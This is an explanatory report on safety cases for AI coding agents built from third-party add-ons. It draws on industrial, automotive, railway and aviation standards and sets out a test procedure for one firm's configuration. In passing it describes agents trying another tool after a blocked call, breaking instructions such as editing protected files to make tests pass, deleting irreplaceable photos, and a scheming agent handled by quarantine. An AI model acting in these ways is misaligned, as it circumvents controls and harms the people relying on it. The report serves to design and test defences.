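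The firm could also have broken its contract with OpenAI, which forbids customers to bypass safety measures. OpenAI doesn't limit this rule to deliberate bypassing, so a firm could arguably break it by installing a badly designed guardrail. The firm would then lose its protection against claims by OpenAI for indirect losses, and would have to cover third-party claims related to the breach without a cap. A firm that had only changed a setting OpenAI offers would have a good defense, since that is hard to call a bypass. Anthropic's main terms have no equivalent clause, but they require customers to follow a separate usage policy.

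### Can adding a guardrail increase the firm's exposure?

Adding a guardrail can increase a firm's liability, although a guardrail that works should usually reduce it by preventing accidents. Losing OpenAI's or Anthropic's indemnity does not increase the firm's exposure for safety failures, because neither indemnity covers them.

Promises about the guardrail are a bigger danger. Under American negligence law, a company that takes on the job of protecting others can be liable if it does so carelessly and either increases the risk of harm or leads people to rely on its protection. If the firm told customers that an independent system checked every change to their photos, some might have relied on that and not made their own backups, even after the firm turned the system off because of false alarms. A firm that had never installed a guardrail wouldn't have made that promise.

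A guardrail also produces records that a court can order the firm to hand over. If the log shows that the guardrail flagged the deletion and an employee approved it without looking, the photo owners will have much better evidence of negligence. But the log could instead show that the firm responded sensibly and a supplier was at fault. Without the log, the firm might be unable to prove which of its suppliers should share the cost of damages.

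A firm could also be negligent if it lets an agent delete irreplaceable files with no backup or check, because a simple precaution was available. In this example, the simplest precaution is to deny the agent permission to delete anything in the photo store. The firm can set that rule itself, without relying on a guardrail vendor whose liability may be capped at a year's fees.

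## How can a safety claim be made to survive add-ons?

The firm needs no help to stop its agent from deleting photos. But it can't check most of the developer's safety claims, because it doesn't know what they depend on. In August 2026, after the RobotCorp trial, Barrett and colleagues proposed that developers should remedy this by accepting that a model will be a component in other people's systems and supplying a component safety case with it. This is a safety argument written for the company that will build on the model, and frontier developers don't currently provide one.

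The proposal has three parts. The examples in the table are invented.

| Part | What the developer would supply | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Assumptions of use | The conditions under which the claims hold, and what the integrator must do to meet them | The model receives the user's whole message |
| Failure and vulnerability analysis | The known ways the model can fail or come under attack, and how likely they are | After a blocked tool call, the model sometimes tries another tool |
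| Evaluation data | Test results for an identified configuration, in a form integrators can use in their own safety cases | Results for one model version, harness and set of permissions |

RobotCorp's team could have used the developer's evaluation data when designing its checks. Without it, the team had to guess how capable a hostile coding agent might be. They assumed an agent that writes code at least as well as RobotCorp's best reviewer, has read the whole codebase and can spread an attack over any number of changes. The developer's results could have shown whether this assumption was too pessimistic or not pessimistic enough.

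### Precedents in factories, cars and railways

Barrett and colleagues borrowed the idea from older industries. IEC 61508 is a general international standard for electronic safety systems, such as one that closes a valve when a tank is too full. Someone who buys a level sensor for a tank doesn't know the sensor's design, and the maker knows how the sensor can fail but not which tank it will protect. The standard therefore requires the maker to provide a safety manual.

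The 61508 Association's *Functional Safety Certificates and Safety Manuals* (2022) explains that a safety manual includes the component's intended uses, failure modes and required maintenance, as well as the designers' assumptions and instructions for reporting failures to the maker. The maker must have evidence for every claim. If customers can assemble the product in many ways, the manual must also list the arrangements suitable for safety work, because some may achieve no safety rating. A manual for a coding agent could similarly list the harnesses and kinds of proxy that the developer has tested.

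The car industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, covers a "safety element out of context", a component whose supplier doesn't know which car it will go into. According to a guideline from ZVEI, a German industry association, the supplier writes down the safety requirements it expects the component to meet and its assumptions about how the component will be used. The component's safety claims hold only if the buyer meets every assumption that applies. If the buyer can't meet one, it has to add another safety measure or choose a different component.

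ZVEI analyses the software for a steering lock, which must engage only when the car is stationary. If the software receives a speed of zero while the car is moving, a lock that works perfectly could still engage on a motorway. The lock's safety therefore depends on a valid speed signal from elsewhere in the car. A coding agent depends similarly on its proxy, since even a model that follows every instruction it receives can't follow one that the proxy has removed.

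Under ZVEI's guideline, the buyer must also make sure that nothing in the car calls functions it doesn't need. Similarly, if a plugin for repairing tests includes a tool for publishing software, the firm should block that tool even if nobody intends to use it.

Railway engineers call their assumptions of use "safety-related application conditions". CENELEC's *Railway Application* (2026), the new edition of the European signalling standard EN 50129, includes a template for managing them. It also separates the generic safety case for a product from the specific case for one installation. A railway can reuse the generic case if it shows that its own line meets the conditions.

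These conditions can also cause problems. Bitsch, Feucht and Gough (2009), in *Safety-Related Application Conditions*, warn that a long list is hard to manage and that strict conditions can make a product impractical. An ambiguous condition can be dangerous, because the user may never take the precaution its author intended. For a coding agent, "Maintain adequate oversight" would be a poor condition because it is much harder to check than "A person must approve every change to the production database."

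### How aviation approves other companies' modifications

A safety manual helps a customer use a component as its maker intended. Aviation also has a procedure for modifications the original maker had no part in. Suppose a company wants to fit its satellite antenna to an airliner that another company designed. The airliner already has a type certificate, the regulator's approval of its design. Under the US rules in eCFR's *Supplemental Type Certificates*, the antenna company must apply to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a supplemental certificate if the design change is major. A change that is extensive enough requires a new type certificate.

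The applicant has to show that the altered aircraft meets the applicable requirements, so evidence about the antenna alone isn't enough. The FAA's *Supplemental Type Certificates* explains that the approval covers both the modification and its effect on the original design.

The company that holds the supplemental certificate is then responsible for the change. The FAA requires it to report failures and defects, supply instructions for keeping the modified aircraft airworthy, and redesign the modification if the regulator orders a correction. Anyone else needs the holder's written permission to use the certificate to alter an aircraft.

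FAA's *Field Approvals & Supplemental Type Certificates (STCs)* describes two narrower kinds of certificate. A "one-only" certificate covers a single aircraft, identified by its serial number, and a "no-hazard" certificate covers a convenience feature that the safety rules don't require.

Under a similar system for AI, the guardrail vendor would apply for approval and test the complete agent with its guardrail installed. The vendor would also have to fix the guardrail if it later caused harm. A cost-tracking proxy might need only a no-hazard approval, based on evidence that it passes everything through unchanged. The firm could seek a one-only approval for its exact configuration.

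### Where the comparison fails

An aircraft's approved design stays the same until someone formally changes it. OpenAI, by contrast, published its system cards for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 eleven weeks apart. At that pace, it would release about 14 models in the roughly three years that European countries have to withdraw standards that conflict with the new EN 50129. If a guardrail vendor needed six months to get approval for one model, a newer model would usually be out before the approval came.

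Unlike a level sensor, a model also has no fixed purpose. A coding agent will attempt almost anything a programmer asks, so its developer can't list the safety requirements for every use. The developer could limit its claim to one use, such as repairing tests in a copy of the code with no access to customer data. That claim would be easier to support but would cover less of what customers do.

Models are also hard to characterise. The 61508 Association warns that even hardware makers can predict failure rates only to within a factor of ten. ZVEI treats ordinary software differently because software has no failure probability in this sense, as a fault either breaks a safety requirement or doesn't. A language model resembles hardware in that it may handle the same request safely in one session and dangerously in the next. But its failure rate depends on the text it reads and on how hard an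 attacker tries, so a rate measured in one set of tests may not apply elsewhere.

The older methods work best for assumptions that engineers can check directly, such as how messages are routed, whether they are complete, and what permissions are set. They work less well for assumptions about how a model will react to new text, because a skill's instructions can affect everything the agent does next, whereas an antenna connects to an aircraft at a limited number of points.

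### A procedure for the firm

Until developers publish their assumptions, the firm has to infer them from system cards and product documentation. Its engineers first record the configuration. They can start with OpenAI's list of what evaluators should report about a tested system and add the version of every add-on, the proxy's settings, the permission rules and the systems the agent can reach. A script can collect most of this each night and flag any changes.

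The engineers then compare the record with the assumptions. This is a sample list for the firm's coding agent, with its test-repair skill, proxy and guardrail:

| Assumption | What could break it | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Requests go to the model version the developer tested | The proxy switches models during an outage | Inspect the proxy's settings and logs |
| The model receives the user's whole message | The proxy trims long requests, or the guardrail deletes text that looks like a command | Send marked messages of different lengths and inspect what leaves the proxy |
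| The developer's server reviews the agent's actions | The proxy or guardrail removes the request for a review | Inspect outgoing requests and returned verdicts |
| Every tool call goes through the firm's permission rules | The skill pre-approves tools or adds a hook | Read the skill's files, then attempt a forbidden but harmless call |
| The agent stops when it can't finish without breaking an instruction | The skill tells it to continue until every test passes | Run tasks in which the agent ought to stop |
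| The agent can't change customer data | Someone gives it a production password | Check what its accounts can do |

The engineers can also use the list to decide what to recheck after a change. A new spending chart in the proxy affects none of these assumptions, so they only record it. A new fallback setting affects the first assumption, which they can check in minutes. If the wording of the skill changes, they should rerun the tasks in which the agent ought to stop. If the developer releases a new model, or the engineers can't tell which assumptions a change affects, they should repeat every check.

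Suppose the first comparison finds three problems. The proxy is set to use another company's model during outages, so the engineers turn that off and accept that the agent will sometimes be unavailable. The guardrail deletes suspicious text from messages, so they set it to block the whole message and notify the user. The skill includes an instruction to keep going until every test passes. The programmers like it because it saves them time, so the engineers decide to test its effect before they remove it.

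### What 300 runs can show

The engineers write 300 different tasks in which the agent can make the tests pass only by breaking an instruction, for example by editing a protected file. The agent should instead stop and report the problem. The engineers run the complete configuration on disposable copies of the code and count any attempt to break the instruction as a failure, even if the guardrail blocks it.

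Suppose there are no failures. The highest failure rate *p* that is still compatible with this result at 95% confidence comes from

(1 − *p*)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

which gives *p* ≈ 0.0099, or about 1%. If the true rate were any higher, the engineers would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing 300 clean runs. Stricter limits need many more runs:

| Limit on the failure rate | Runs needed, all without a failure |
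|---|---|
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

Even an agent with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the 1% limit, would complete 300 runs without a failure only 22% of the time. The firm could instead plan 473 runs and allow one failure, which supports the same limit. It has to choose the plan before testing, because adding runs only after a bad result gives an unsafe agent a second chance to pass.

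The result applies only to tasks like the ones in the test. Running one task 300 times would show how the agent handles that task and little else. A random sample can also miss rare configurations or inputs that a deliberate search would find. If the agent faced 20 such situations a month, a 1% failure rate would still mean about one failure every five months. The firm therefore needs to limit the damage a single failure can do.

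If the agent fails, the engineers should run the same tasks without the skill. Suppose it fails six times with the skill and never without it. If the skill made no difference, all six failures would occur in the runs with the skill only about 1.5% of the time, so the skill is probably responsible.

If each run cost $1 and took ten minutes, the 300 runs would cost $300 and take five hours with ten running at once. Writing 300 good tasks would take longer, but the firm could reuse them after each update.

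### Rolling back and reporting failures

The firm should keep the last tested version of each add-on, along with its settings, so it can restore them if an update fails a test. Going back isn't always safe, since an old version may have a known security flaw. The firm may also be unable to restore an old model if the developer has withdrawn it. In that case, the firm can do what RobotCorp planned and let the agent suggest changes but not make them until the agent passes the tests.

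Restoring old software doesn't undo what the agent has already done. RobotCorp's plan was to suspend the agent if anyone confirmed that it was scheming, and to withdraw all the code it had contributed since the last verified version. The company would rehearse this with a real alarm, timing the suspension and checking that the quarantine caught all of that code. But any bad code would stay in the product until the alarm. For the photo app, the firm also needs backups, because a record of the agent's actions can't bring back a deleted photo.

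The firm should report failures to both the developer and the add-on's maker. In the example, the skill's author could rewrite the instruction to keep going. The developer could check whether its model overreacts to similar instructions in other skills, which might affect its published claims. A useful report would include the configuration record, the failed tasks, and the results with and without the skill, but leave out passwords and customer data.

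### Standards, certificates and approval programmes in 2026

In February the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched a programme on standards for AI agents. According to ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026), the programme supports industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agent security and identity. The law firm Pillsbury reports that NIST asked for comments on agent security by 9 March and on agent identity by 2 April.

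*Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), published in October, is the second post in a NIST series on agents' identity and authorisation. Better identification could help a firm establish which agent took an action and on whose authority, but it wouldn't show whether a skill had made that agent more likely to break an instruction.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), also from October, is closer to the firm's procedure. In it, NIST and two US security agencies, NSA and CISA, set out ten voluntary practices, including keeping evidence, shutting down unwanted activity, checking containment before an agent resumes work and informing the people affected. The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, but may also apply to companies that use such agents.

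The document defines an agent as a system that typically includes both a model and the software around it, so changing the harness changes the agent. But its definition of a "control incident" excludes actions that an adversary directed. If the firm's agent misread a request and broke a rule against deleting photos, that could count as a control incident, but it wouldn't if instructions in a malicious skill caused the deletion. The firm should investigate and report both kinds of deletion, and it may not know at first which kind occurred.

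ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard, allows an auditor to certify how a company manages its AI work. The certificate covers the company's processes, so it provides little evidence that a particular guardrail works with a particular agent.

The 61508 Association's experience suggests caution about future certificates for add-ons. Anyone can issue a functional safety certificate, and it may cover only a few clauses of a standard. National bodies accredit some certifiers, which adds a check but doesn't guarantee good work. The association considers a certificate insufficient without a safety manual, because IEC 61508 requires the manual but not the certificate. A firm that sees a "certified" badge on a guardrail should therefore find out which model, harness and settings the certifier tested, and whether the certificate covers later versions.

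Developers check add-ons less thoroughly than an aviation regulator would check aircraft modifications. Anthropic reviews the plugins in its directory but doesn't vouch for them, and OpenAI doesn't vouch for third-party ChatGPT apps. An equivalent of aviation's supplemental type certificate would require a developer or an independent body to publish safety results for the agent with the add-on installed, and someone to take responsibility for later repairs.

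### Cost, growth, lock-in and blame

Component safety cases would cost money. Electronic Specifier's *Components taken out of context* quotes car-chip suppliers on what safety requirements add to their work. One estimated 20–30% more documentation, and another estimated 30–40% more effort overall, though he found the effect on cost less drastic than people might expect. A developer that has already run its tests should find it much cheaper to publish the assumptions behind them. Volunteers who write skills can't do the work of a full safety case, but a marketplace could ask them for a short list of the tools, network access and standing instructions each skill uses. The developer can save its most thorough tests for agents that could do serious damage.

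Each optional add-on also doubles the number of possible configurations. Ten add-ons allow 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 300 times would take 307,200 runs. The firm needs to test only the combination it uses. A developer or guardrail vendor that wants to cover more can test six combinations, chosen so that every pair of add-ons appears with both on, both off, and each on without the other. At 300 runs per combination, that takes 1,800 runs. These tests could reveal that a long skill and a proxy that trims messages are dangerous together, but they might miss a problem that occurs only when three add-ons are combined.

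A developer might shut out competitors through the assumptions behind its safety claims, for instance by making the claims depend on its own gateway. There is sometimes a good technical reason for this, but the developer can usually describe the behaviour it needs without naming a product. For example, the requirement "The proxy must pass the request for a review unchanged" lets customers use any proxy that does so. A developer also has a conflict of interest if it decides which of its competitors' add-ons to approve. In aviation, outsiders can apply directly to the regulator for approval, which reduces this problem.

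The objection about blame is harder to answer, because a developer could list so many conditions that every customer breaks at least one, and then disown any accident. The documents could also become what Feakins and colleagues call "paper safety", a bureaucratic exercise that gets a system approved without making it safer. Each assumption should therefore come with a reason, a practical check and the evidence that it matters. But leaving an assumption out of the document doesn't remove it. RobotCorp would still have lacked DeepMind's oversight if nobody had pointed it out. A customer can at least dispute a written assumption before buying the product.
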